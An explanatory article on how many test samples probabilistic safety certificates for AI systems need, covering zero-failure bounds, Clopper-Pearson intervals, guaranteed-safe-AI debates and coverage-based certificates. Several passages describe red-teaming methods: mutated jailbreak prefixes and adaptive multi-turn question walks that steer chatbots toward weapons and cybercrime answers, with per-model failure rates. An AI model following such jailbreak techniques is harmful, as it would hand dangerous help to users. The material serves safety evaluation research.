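# How many samples a probabilistic safety certificate needs for high-dimensional AI systems

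## What does a probabilistic safety certificate promise?

A probabilistic safety certificate is a statement, backed by a finite sample of tests, that a system violates a safety requirement with at most a small probability. The idea comes from statistics and from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies when conclusions from limited examples hold for new ones. Control engineers apply it to robots and vehicles. It is harder to apply to AI systems because their inputs are so large. A camera image or a conversation amounts to thousands or millions of numbers, and for some kinds of certificate the required number of tests grows exponentially with the size of the input. For other kinds, the required number depends on how much the developer used the tests to shape the system, and not on input size.

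Suppose a company wants to certify that its chatbot does not give dangerous instructions. It first needs a *specification*, a rule that defines safe behaviour, such as "no reply may contain instructions of real use to someone building a chemical weapon". It also needs a *judge* to apply the rule to actual replies. The judge could be a panel of chemists, a program that searches for forbidden phrases, or a second language model. If the judge makes mistakes, the certificate covers the replies that the judge marks as unsafe, which may differ from the replies that are unsafe.

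The company also has to decide where its test prompts come from. The *input distribution*, written P, is the probability distribution from which it draws them, for instance a random selection from everything that users typed last month. The *violation probability*, V, is the chance that a new prompt from P leads to an unsafe reply. (A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, so V takes in the randomness of the reply as well as the choice of prompt.)

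Nobody knows V, so the company can only draw N prompts, run them and count the failures. It first chooses the highest violation probability it will tolerate, ε, and the confidence it wants, 1−δ. The *sample complexity* is the number of samples needed to reach a given ε and δ. If ε is 0.001 and the confidence is 99%, so that δ is 0.01, about 4,600 prompts are enough, provided that none of them produces a failure.

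### Two layers of probability

Two different chances are at work in such a certificate. There is the chance that a new prompt leads to an unsafe reply, which ε limits. There is also the chance that the company drew an unlucky test sample, in which dangerous prompts happened to be scarcer than they are in P, and δ limits that. Written out:

Pr over the draw of N test prompts [ the company issues the certificate, but V > ε ] ≤ δ,

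where V = Pr over one new prompt x from P [ the reply to x is unsafe ].

A confidence of 99% means that a chatbot with a violation probability above ε has at most a 1% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a certified chatbot is safe. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 chatbots, all with violation probabilities above ε. On average, up to ten will pass by luck, and every certificate issued will be false even though the test meets its 99% guarantee. How far a certificate can be trusted therefore also depends on how many of the tested systems are bad, which δ does not account for.

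### All inputs, or all but a fraction

"Safe on all inputs" would mean that no prompt, however odd or malicious, produces a dangerous reply. The certificate above is much weaker because it allows failures on a fraction ε of the prompts that P generates. At ten million prompts a day, an ε of 0.001 allows 10,000 unsafe replies daily, and the company doesn't learn which prompts cause them. It is doubtful that anyone could make a chatbot safe on all inputs. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no set of guardrails can enforce a policy against every adversarial prompt.

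The case for settling for the weaker goal is most developed for "embodied" AI, meaning AI models that control physical machines. He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, distinguish provable deterministic safety, where the system is safe in every scenario s that its environment can produce, from provable probabilistic safety, where

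E over scenarios s from P [ f(s) ] < ε.

Here f(s) is 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the failure rate. They think the deterministic goal is out of reach for machines in complicated surroundings. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the environment, and decades of work on self-driving cars have not produced a proof that any car will never crash on real roads. Numerical thresholds for acceptable risk already exist. For aircraft they cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and for self-driving cars a crash rate of 5×10⁻⁷ "per population", which half the respondents in a survey found acceptable. They plan to prove an upper bound on the remaining risk, then improve the machine and prove a smaller one, repeating until the bound is small enough.

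This is an argument, not an experiment, and the low thresholds also make certification by sampling difficult. As He and colleagues point out, failures in safety-critical systems are so rare that most of the data carry little information about them. A tester using plain sampling would need billions of failure-free flight hours to support a figure of 10⁻⁹. He and colleagues also prefer sampling scenarios directly to reasoning through an explicit model of the environment, such as a set of states that the machine almost never leaves. A model loose enough to cover every corner case treats many harmless states as dangerous, and the resulting bound is too high to be useful. That seems right, but direct sampling depends on choosing P correctly, because the scenarios have to come from the conditions in which the machine will actually operate.

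### Three tasks with different costs

The number of samples a certificate needs depends heavily on how the company uses them. In the simplest case, *testing a system fixed in advance*, the company freezes the chatbot before drawing the prompts and changes nothing in response to the results. Neither the length of the prompts nor the number of weights in the model affects the number of samples needed, because each test is just a random draw that comes out safe or unsafe.

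The analysis changes when the company uses the same data to choose a decision and to certify it. A decision is anything chosen using the data, such as a controller, a threshold or a set of weights. Suppose the chatbot fails on 20 of the 4,600 prompts, and the company adds a filter to fix this. In the extreme case, the filter could be a list of those 20 prompts. The combined system would then have no failures on the sample, but its violation probability on new prompts would barely change. A filter with one adjustable number, the risk score above which it refuses to answer, can't be fitted to the sample nearly as closely. *Decision complexity* measures how freely the decision could be fitted to the data. It can be d, the number of variables the company adjusted, or the length of the shortest description of the result; other measures suit other kinds of decision. The guarantee must also take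 a different form. The decision varies with the sample, and so does its violation probability, so the guarantee must hold for whichever decision the company ends up choosing.

The most demanding task is *proving safety everywhere*, including on inputs that nobody has tested. Sometimes an engineer can do this without samples, by reasoning from a program's code or a machine's equations. Where those are missing or too complicated, the engineer can use tests instead, but only with an assumption that ties untested inputs to tested ones. A common choice is a limit on how fast the system's output can change as its input changes, so that one safe test shows that inputs close to it are safe too. The engineer then needs a test near every possible input, and how many tests that takes depends on the *input dimension* n, the number of separate numbers that make up an input. A colour image of 224 by 224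 pixels has n of about 150,000. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (word fragments), each of which the model represents by 4,000 numbers, has n of four million. Dividing each dimension into just ten intervals gives 10ⁿ cells to test.

Control theorists make similar distinctions. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which checks a given system against a specification, from synthesis, which designs a controller to meet it. For either task, engineers who have data but no reliable model need what the survey calls an out-of-sample guarantee, one that extends from the behaviour they recorded to behaviour they did not. The survey sorts the available guarantees into three families. Some are statistical and rest on random sampling, some rest on a limit to the rate of change, as above, and the rest use known structure,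 for example that raising an input can only raise the output. In all three families, methods that divide the space of states and inputs into a grid need a grid that grows exponentially with dimension.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper whose co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that AI needs safety guarantees because testing is not enough. Testing and red-teaming (hiring people to attack the model) can reveal failures, but the paper argues that finding none establishes little. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4%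 per decade. Above some level of risk, the paper argues, developers should have to supply a number that society can hold them to, such as the yearly frequency of accidents of a given size.

Their design has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that covers all inputs, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or, failing those, an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computing time. In the formal version, a specification assigns each pair of AI and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number.

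A certificate from sampled prompts fits this scheme only loosely. As a world model, P is very limited, since it describes which prompts arrive but not what people do with the replies. The verifier also falls short. On a scale from 0 to 10, Dalrymple and colleagues ask for at least level 8, and level 9 is a bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, whereas a bound from a random sample is wrong with probability up to δ. They do accept plain testing as the simplest kind of quantitative assessment. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The confidence in that conclusion is about 63%, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test. Their main worry is with P. Human drivers may behave more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used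 to them, and the million miles would then describe conditions that no longer exist. ChatGPT's first day illustrates the same problem, because the users who broke it chose their prompts to break it.

The main objection to the proposal is that mathematical proofs apply to models of the world, not to the world itself. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) illustrates this objection with NASA's Perseverance mission. Engineers verified that the lander's onboard software was free of certain internal errors, but nobody had a proof that the craft would land safely on Mars, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Given this limit, the critics doubt that anyone could prove that a drone will never hurt a person or that a chatbot will never misinform.

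The proposal does not depend on certainty. Ammann rejects the choice between complete proof and mere estimate, since one can also prove a bound on a probability, for instance that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating. The world model behind such a bound has to be sound, but it need not be exact. A model that only places the temperature below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature stays below 50, and that may be all the proof requires. The calculation can also include uncertainty about the model itself. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a system provably meets its specification within a world model that is wrong with probability at most η at each step. Over T steps in the real world, it then meets the specification with probability at least (1−η)^T. This guarantee can weaken quickly. If η is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after a thousand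 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

The two sides disagree less about the chatbot than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues use a ban on "harmful" advice to show how hard specifications are to write. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A ban only on advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Ammann, a leading advocate of the approach, concedes that it is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for systems like electrical grids and supply chains. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the position paper took shape and turned down co-authorship, replied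 in the comments that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains when discussing whether the approach is feasible, and the urgent need to make frontier AI safe when discussing why it is important. The complaint has some force, because the paper uses ChatGPT as its example of why testing fails, and Ammann does not expect the alternative to work for that kind of system.

The proposal has since moved towards software, with cybersecurity as the initial focus for applications. Dalrymple had been directing a programme on these lines, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency would put its effort into general verification tools instead of specialised AI systems, because frontier AI had advanced so quickly. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), written after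 she became the programme's director, gives a further reason: international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" now looks less likely. Neither reason affects whether proofs about physical or social outcomes are possible.

Proving properties of code now takes much less labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. A compiled program has an exact mathematical meaning, and a security property can have one too, but "dangerous instructions" has no exact definition so far. A company that wants a safety figure for its chatbot still has to sample prompts and judge the replies.

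## How many tests certify a system that is already fixed?

Suppose the company freezes its chatbot and then draws N prompts independently from P. If the violation probability is V, each reply is safe with probability 1−V, and all N are safe with probability (1−V)^N. A chatbot that ought to fail has V above ε, so its chance of passing is below (1−ε)^N. To keep that chance within δ, the company needs

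(1−ε)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(1/δ) / [−ln(1−ε)].

For small ε, −ln(1−ε) is very slightly larger than ε, so N = ln(1/δ)/ε clean tests are always enough.

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3, so after N tests without a failure, V is at most about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for violation probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. An ε of 10⁻⁶ takes about 3 million. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies the number of tests by only 4.6, whereas each tenfold cut in ε multiplies it by ten.

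As expected for a system fixed in advance, the input dimension n appears nowhere in this derivation.

Cleverer analysis of the results can't reduce the number of tests the company needs. A chatbot with V just above ε passes all N tests with probability just under (1−ε)^N. When it passes, its record is identical to a flawless chatbot's, so any procedure that certifies a flawless chatbot must certify this one too. If N is below the number in the rule, the bad chatbot is certified with probability above δ, which breaks the guarantee. Studying the prompts doesn't help unless the company assumes something about where failures lie. The bad chatbot might fail only on some odd set of prompts with total probability slightly above ε, and until a test lands in that set, nobody can tell the two chatbots apart.

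*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this calculation to eight public test suites for language models. The table gives the chance that a model with a given violation probability passes every test in a suite. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100.

| True violation probability | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
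|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Passing every AdvBench prompt is good evidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000.

These figures assume independent prompts, but benchmark prompts are often paraphrases of one another. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the sample is equivalent to an independent sample about 29% of its size. AdvBench would then count as roughly 150 prompts, and a run with no failures would bound V at about 2% instead of 0.57%. The correction is approximate, but positive correlation within families certainly loosens the bound.

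A test result with no failures supports no bound on the failure rate unless N, the number of tests, is known. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about the 0% results in developers' safety reports, some of which omit N. Even when a report gives a count, it may be counting repeated attempts at one task, which are not independent draws from a distribution of tasks.

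### When some tests fail

A single failure in 2,995 tests doesn't make certification impossible, but it raises the bound. The standard method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. Suppose m of the N tests fail. The upper bound on V is the value p at which a result this good, m failures or fewer, would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ (i = 0 to m) C(N, i) pⁱ (1−p)^(N−i) = δ,

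where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of N. Any larger violation probability would make the observed result too unlikely. With m = 0 the sum has one term, (1−p)^N, and the zero-failure rule comes back. For a two-sided interval, which *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) sets out, the tester allots δ/2 to each end and finds the lower bound in the same way, from the chance of m failures or more.

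To certify an ε of 0.001 at 95% confidence, the company needs 4,742 tests if it allows one failure, about 6,300 if it allows two, and about 17,000 if it allows ten. It has to choose N in advance. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure, and then extends the run to 4,742, hoping to see no more. A chatbot with V of 0.001 would pass at one stage or the other with probability 7.6%, rather than the intended 5%.

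Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler alternative. With probability at least 1−δ,

V ≤ m/N + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N ).

Hoeffding's inequality also works for scores anywhere between 0 and 1, but it is very loose when failures are rare. With no failures, bringing the upper bound on the failure rate down to ε takes ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) tests. For an ε of 0.001, that is about 1.5 million tests, 500 times the number in the zero-failure rule. The bound is loose because it has to hold even for outcomes as variable as a fair coin's, whose average settles slowly. Outcomes that are nearly always "safe" vary much less, and Clopper-Pearson gives a tighter bound for them because it uses the exact probabilities for each failure rate p.

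Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding bounds already differ widely at a few hundred samples. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 2.8% with Clopper-Pearson and about 8% with Hoeffding. These are rates per prompt. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so outsiders can't calculate the rate per response, which is what matters to users.

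### Certificates for language models

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, used Clopper-Pearson intervals to certify how often a model treats people differently because of their gender or race. One test is a pair of prompts that are identical except for the group they mention, and the model fails if a bias detector finds a disparity between the two replies. Before each pair the researchers put a random prefix, from one of three distributions:

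- 100 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary;
- a known jailbreak (a text written to make a model ignore its safety training), with extra instructions inserted with probability 0.2 and each token replaced at random with probability 0.01;
- the same jailbreak with random noise added to the numbers that represent it inside the model, which is possible only for open models.

Each of the 250 gender prompts and 48 race prompts had its own certificate, with N = 50 and 95% confidence. The models were current in 2024. On the gender prompts with random tokens, the average range for the violation probability was no worse than 0 to 8% for any model. With the altered jailbreaks, it was 0 to 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4 to 20% for GPT-4, 17 to 40% for Gemini 1.0 Pro and 58 to 78% for Mistral 7B. GPT-4's result is the most informative because the model gave unbiased replies 99.9% of the time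 with the unaltered jailbreak, so a benchmark with that one fixed attack would have missed the weakness.

If a model passes all 50 tests, the two-sided confidence interval for its failure rate is still 0 to 7.1%. The best results in the study are close to that limit, so they can't distinguish a model that fails once in twenty attempts from one that never fails. Fifty tests are enough to show that a model is bad, but it takes about 3,000 to show that its failure rate is at most one in a thousand.

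*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to whole conversations, since a user can approach a forbidden topic gradually. Its framework, C3LLM, starts from 68 harmful requests in the public benchmark HarmBench, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. The researchers had language models write milder questions related to each request, such as one about Alfred Nobel's career instead of one about explosives, and kept 100 for each request. These questions form a graph in which two are linked if their similarity in meaning scores between 0.4 and 0.8, so that linked questions are related but not near-copies.

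A conversation is a random walk of five questions on this graph. Wang and colleagues model it as a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The state holds whatever the next choice requires, such as the question just asked and, in one version, whether the model refused to answer it. The probability of a conversation is then the probability of its opening question multiplied by the probability of each later step. They used four such distributions:

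- questions drawn from the whole set regardless of links, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak in front;
- a walk along the links;
- a walk along the links that must end on a question close to the harmful request;
- an adaptive walk that leans towards the harmful request after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

For every request and distribution, they ran 50 conversations, with GPT-4o as the judge, and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. Each five-turn conversation counts as one test because each turn depends on those before it. The table gives the median range for each model under whichever of the four distributions produced the highest figures.

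| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1–17% | 0–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0–11% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10–34% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21–49% | 43–72% |
| Mistral Large | 55–82% | 65–89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55–82% | 72–94% |

For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower bound on the share of cybercrime conversations that end in a catastrophic reply is typically above 70% in the worst distribution. In 157 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime request and distribution, the model's lower bound was more than five percentage points above its failure rate when the same questions were sent one at a time. It exceeded the failure rate for a fixed set of five-question attacks by that margin in only 22 of the 160.

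Wang and colleagues chose N = 50 because the ranges narrowed little beyond that. This is reasonable for ranking models whose failure rates differ as widely as these, but a median over many requests is not itself a certificate. The 68 requests, four distributions and six models produce 1,632 certificates, and at 95% confidence about 80 of them could be wrong. For 95% confidence that they all hold, the researchers would have to divide δ by 1,632, which multiplies the tests needed for a zero-failure certificate by about 3.5.

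Writing a new prompt distribution for every property is laborious, and a mistake can easily make the samples dependent on each other. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a programming language for the task. A Lumos program describes a graph of things that could appear in a prompt, draws a random part of it, turns that part into text or an image, and passes the judged replies to a statistical method such as Clopper-Pearson. Every run starts from the same state with fresh randomness. Any outside tool, including the judge, must keep no memory between runs and must not change during the test. Otherwise, the samples are no longer independent draws from one distribution. The earlier bias and conversation certificates can be written as Lumos programs.

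A new application involved testing two small models that answer questions about images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on scenes from a driving simulator, with a stated sample size of 200 for each type of scene. When the models were asked whether a right turn was possible and the road was clear, Qwen2-VL had a certified violation probability of 12 to 22% in clear weather and 90 to 97% in heavy rain. Llava had 4 to 11% in clear weather and 38 to 50% in heavy rain. Qwen2-VL's reported accuracy of 83.2% on this question in clear weather is impossible with exactly 200 yes-or-no answers, and its certified range fits 250 better. On whether the car needed to stop, Llava was wrong in 70 to 81% of clear-weather scenes.

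*Lumos* presents the right-turn result as a critical safety failure, but the specification counts any "no" as a violation. In the printed example, Qwen2-VL's answer is not to turn because visibility is poor, which is wrong but hardly dangerous. Llava made a much worse error in one of the braking scenes, where its output told the car that the road was clear when a barrier stood in front of it.

### What the certificate leaves out

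All of these figures hold only for the distribution that the researchers constructed. With the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4's median range on cybercrime was 3 to 21% for random questions and jailbreaks, and 20 to 47% for the adaptive walk. Neither range estimates how often real users get dangerous help, because nobody knows how often real conversations resemble either kind. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A test that finds no failures on one distribution puts no limit on the failure rate under another, because the failures may occur on prompts that the test almost never samples but users send constantly. The problem is worse when prompts drift over time or an attacker chooses them.

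Errors by the judge pass straight into the certified figure. Let c be the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches and a the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the relation

judged violation probability = a + (c − a)·V.

If the judge misses half of the unsafe replies, V can be twice the certified bound. In a comparison with human annotators on 490 pairs of replies, the gender bias detector missed 50% of the cases the annotators considered biased, although they agreed with 93% of the cases it flagged. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues accept that the models are probably more biased than their certificates suggest.

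False alarms cause the opposite problem. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies will flag about 30 in a run of 2,995 even if the chatbot is flawless, so the company can't certify an ε of 0.001. Feng and colleagues correct for both kinds of error. People label a small sample, the tester estimates c and a from it, and the passing threshold for the large machine-judged sample includes a margin for the uncertainty in those estimates. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot replies, this method with a good judge certified reliable models more often than the human labels alone did.

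Feng and colleagues illustrate their correction with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels. The correction looks far less attractive when failures are rare. With ε = 0.001 and a judge that flags 90% of unsafe replies (c = 0.9) and 1% of safe ones (a = 0.01), the judged rate is 1.089% for a chatbot exactly at the limit and 1% for a flawless one. By their formula, people would have to label about 34,000 safe replies to give a flawless chatbot a 50% chance of passing. If people judged the test replies directly and made no mistakes, 2,995 replies would be enough. Feng and colleagues also warn that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare.

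The certificate also applies only to one frozen system, including the settings that control how the model samples its replies. *Lumos* estimates, from one reply per prompt at the default settings, that Qwen-3 4B leaked a private email address in 1 to 6% of cases. *Lumos* then uses a tool that analyses the model's output probabilities to bound the probability of a leak over everything the model could generate, and the average range was 24 to 48%.

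Retraining creates a new system, and the company can reuse the old test prompts on it only if nothing learned from them went into the new version. Suppose 20 versions of the chatbot, all slightly worse than an ε of 0.001, take the same 2,995-prompt test. Each has a 5% chance of passing. If they fail on different prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the company will release one that passed. Feng and colleagues give the same warning about choosing a judge. They advise choosing it on separate data or, if that is impossible, applying the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. For 20 versions, this raises N only to about 6,000. But the correction works only if the company lists the candidates before it sees the results, which it can't do if engineers read the failures and patch the chatbot to remove them. The simplest remedy is to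 withhold some data from the engineers. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses three separate sets, one for generating candidate prompts, one for selecting and certifying them, and one for the final evaluation.

Even a certificate with none of these defects can permit a lot of harm at the scale of a popular chatbot. Over a billion requests, an ε of 10⁻³ allows a million unsafe replies on average, and an ε of 10⁻⁶, which requires 3 million clean tests, allows a thousand. Kaur considers 100,000 independent trials the most an evaluator could feasibly run. If all of them are clean, they bound V at about 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 unsafe replies per billion. To certify an average of no more than one unsafe reply per billion, the company would need 3 billion clean tests, three times the number of requests being covered. Some researchers therefore search for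 rare harmful outputs instead of waiting for them to turn up. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the related problem that the Clopper-Pearson lower bound is zero when a sample contains no harmful output.

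## Why do certificates that cover the input space need so many samples?

Any finite number of direct tests leaves the tolerated violation probability ε above zero. A *coverage-based certificate* removes ε by combining a test near every possible input with a limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change between tests.

### From tested points to all inputs

Let g(x) be a safety score for input x: zero or above if the system behaves safely, below zero if it does not. For a robot arm, x could be the starting position and g(x) the distance in centimetres that the arm keeps from a forbidden zone (negative if it enters). The *Lipschitz constant* L bounds how fast the score can change as the input changes:

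|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for any two inputs x and y.

Now suppose that every tested point has a score of at least η, and that every input lies within a distance ρ of some tested point. Take any untested input x, and let xᵢ be the tested point nearest to it. Then

g(x) ≥ g(xᵢ) − L · ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ η − Lρ.

If Lρ ≤ η, the right-hand side is at least zero and x is safe. For example, if moving the arm's starting position by 1 cm changes its distance from the zone by at most 2 cm, a test that ends with 1 cm to spare covers every starting position within half a centimetre of the one tested.

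This conclusion has no ε in it, and no δ either if the engineer chose the test points deliberately and the system contains no randomness. Samari and colleagues point out that engineers can check the condition Lρ ≤ η only after running the tests, because the margin η comes from the worst test result. If η is too small, they have to start again with a finer set of points.

The number of tests must be at least the *covering number*, the smallest number of balls of radius ρ that cover the input space. The simplest cover is a grid with one test at the centre of each cell. If each of n input variables runs from 0 to 1 and is divided into ten intervals, the grid has 10ⁿ cells, so it needs 100 tests for two variables and a million for six.

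Ten intervals per axis also becomes too coarse as the number of variables grows. The distance from the centre of a cell to its corner is √n/20, which for 100 variables is 0.5, half the width of each variable's range. To keep this distance at a fixed ρ, the engineer has to narrow the spacing to 2ρ/√n. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) uses this spacing for its grids. With 100 variables and a ρ of 0.1, the grid needs 50 intervals per axis and about 10^170 cells.

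A better arrangement needs fewer points than the grid, but still too many. In 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.5 has a volume of about 2×10⁻⁷⁰, so covering a cube of volume 1 takes at least 5×10⁶⁹ balls in any arrangement. The grid uses 10¹⁰⁰ balls of the same radius.

The engineer also cannot leave gaps between tested points if L is all they know about the system. Suppose some input x₀ lies further than η/L from every tested point. One possible score function equals η at all the tested points and falls at the maximum rate L towards x₀, where it is below zero. Another equals η everywhere. Both give the same test results, so, as with direct testing, no analysis can tell them apart.

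The value of L matters as much as the number of points, and it is often an estimate. Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest sampling many pairs of states and using the steepest slope between any pair to estimate how fast the controlled system can change. This slope is a lower bound on L, but the proof requires an upper bound. If the sample misses a steeper slope, the certificate may be false even though every input has a tested point nearby.

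### Random tests in place of a grid

If the tests are random draws, some cells will receive several before others receive any. Divide the space into K cells of equal probability. One particular cell is still empty after N draws with probability (1 − 1/K)^N, which is at most e^(−N/K). The chance that any of the K cells is empty is therefore at most K·e^(−N/K), and setting this equal to δ gives

N = K (ln K + ln(1/δ)).

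Drawing random samples until every cell contains at least one is the coupon-collector problem. With six variables and ten intervals per axis, the number of cells, K, is a million. Placing one test in each cell takes a million tests, while filling every cell by random sampling takes about 18.4 million draws for 99% confidence. A random point may also land in a corner of its cell, so it has to cover the cell's full diagonal, twice the distance that a point at the centre has to cover.

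*A Variance-Based Analysis of Sample Complexity for Grid Coverage* (Lyu, 2025) derives a sample count of order K·ln(2K/δ) for a grid of K cells. An earlier bound grew in proportion to 1/δ, so cutting the risk tenfold took ten times as many samples. In a two-dimensional example with 3,249 cells and a δ of 0.01, the new bound lowers the count from 2,852,379 to 43,486. The short derivation above also gives 43,486 if half of δ is allotted to the risk of an empty cell, as Lyu's proof assumes. In simulations with one to three dimensions, the number of samples needed was about 70 to 80% of the new bound.

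Lyu also trained a neural network with each sample size to satisfy a mathematical condition at every point of the space. The condition held at 99.19% of points with the smaller sample and 99.15% with the larger. This supports using the smaller sample for training, but it does not produce a certificate, because the condition still fails at almost 1% of points. A better dependence on δ also does not reduce the factor K. With ten variables and ten intervals per axis, the formula gives 280 billion draws.

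A different route starts from the guarantee that direct testing provides and lifts it to "always safe". It has three steps:

- Call an input *poor* if its score is below η. If N random tests all score η or more, then with confidence 1−δ the poor inputs have a total probability of at most ε = ln(1/δ)/N.
- Suppose that every ball of radius ρ centred on an input has a probability greater than ε. No such ball can then consist entirely of poor inputs, so every input has one within ρ that scores at least η.
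- By the Lipschitz argument, if Lρ ≤ η, every input is safe.

Samari and colleagues present this result for a more general case, in which the engineer also uses the samples to choose the d adjustable numbers in a controller or a proof. The engineer solves an optimisation problem that imposes the safety condition only at the sampled points. This changes only the first step, where ε now depends on d as well as on N and δ. The final guarantee no longer includes the violation probability, but it still includes δ because the sample was random.

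The second step requires so many samples because ε has to be smaller than the probability of the least likely ball. With inputs spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube and a ρ of 0.1, a ball in the interior has a probability of about 2.5×10⁻¹⁰. A ball centred on a corner has only 1/2¹⁰ of that probability, because the rest of the ball lies outside the cube. Certifying an ε below the corner figure at 95% confidence takes about 12 trillion tests without a failure. If P assigns zero probability to some region, no number of tests is enough.

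So far we have assumed that each test reveals the score exactly. If the score is noisy, as with a chatbot whose replies vary, the tester has to average over several tests in each neighbourhood, and the error falls slightly more slowly as N grows. A ball of radius ρ contains roughly Nρⁿ of the N samples, so the average over it has a random error of about 1/√(Nρⁿ). Averaging also blurs the score by up to Lρ. A smaller ball reduces the blur but increases the random error. The two are equal when ρ is of order N^(−1/(n+2)), and the total error is then of the same order. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 10^(n+2) times as many tests, compared with 10ⁿ times as many without noise.

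*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) gives the same rate for a robot arm with a learned controller. Its certificate is a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity like energy that must keep falling for the arm to settle onto its intended path. The paper bounds the worst violation of this condition in the operating region by the average violation in the sample plus a term of order N^(−1/(n+2)). The proof covers the region with balls, but it treats the violation at the centre of each ball as close to the average over the whole sample, which is false in general. For example, if the violation at x is x, for x between 0 and 1, the average is a half and the worst value is 1, however large the sample. When the sample shows no violation, the lifting argument gives a valid bound of order N^(−1/n).

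Both rates are very slow for a real machine. For an arm with two joints and ten state variables, Cirrincione and Fagiolini expect useful bounds from 10,000 to 100,000 samples. At 100,000 samples, N^(−1/12) is still 0.38, and it is multiplied by a constant that grows with L and the size of the region. Their larger test used a seven-joint arm with 35 state variables. At their rate, halving the error term for that arm would take 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) times as many samples, although they write that the bound "degrades gracefully" for arms with more joints.

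### Why text is worse

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different prompts of exactly 20 tokens. Suppose a safe result for one prompt also applied to every prompt that differs from it by a single token. Each test would then cover about two million prompts, and the tester would still need at least 5×10⁹³ tests to cover them all.

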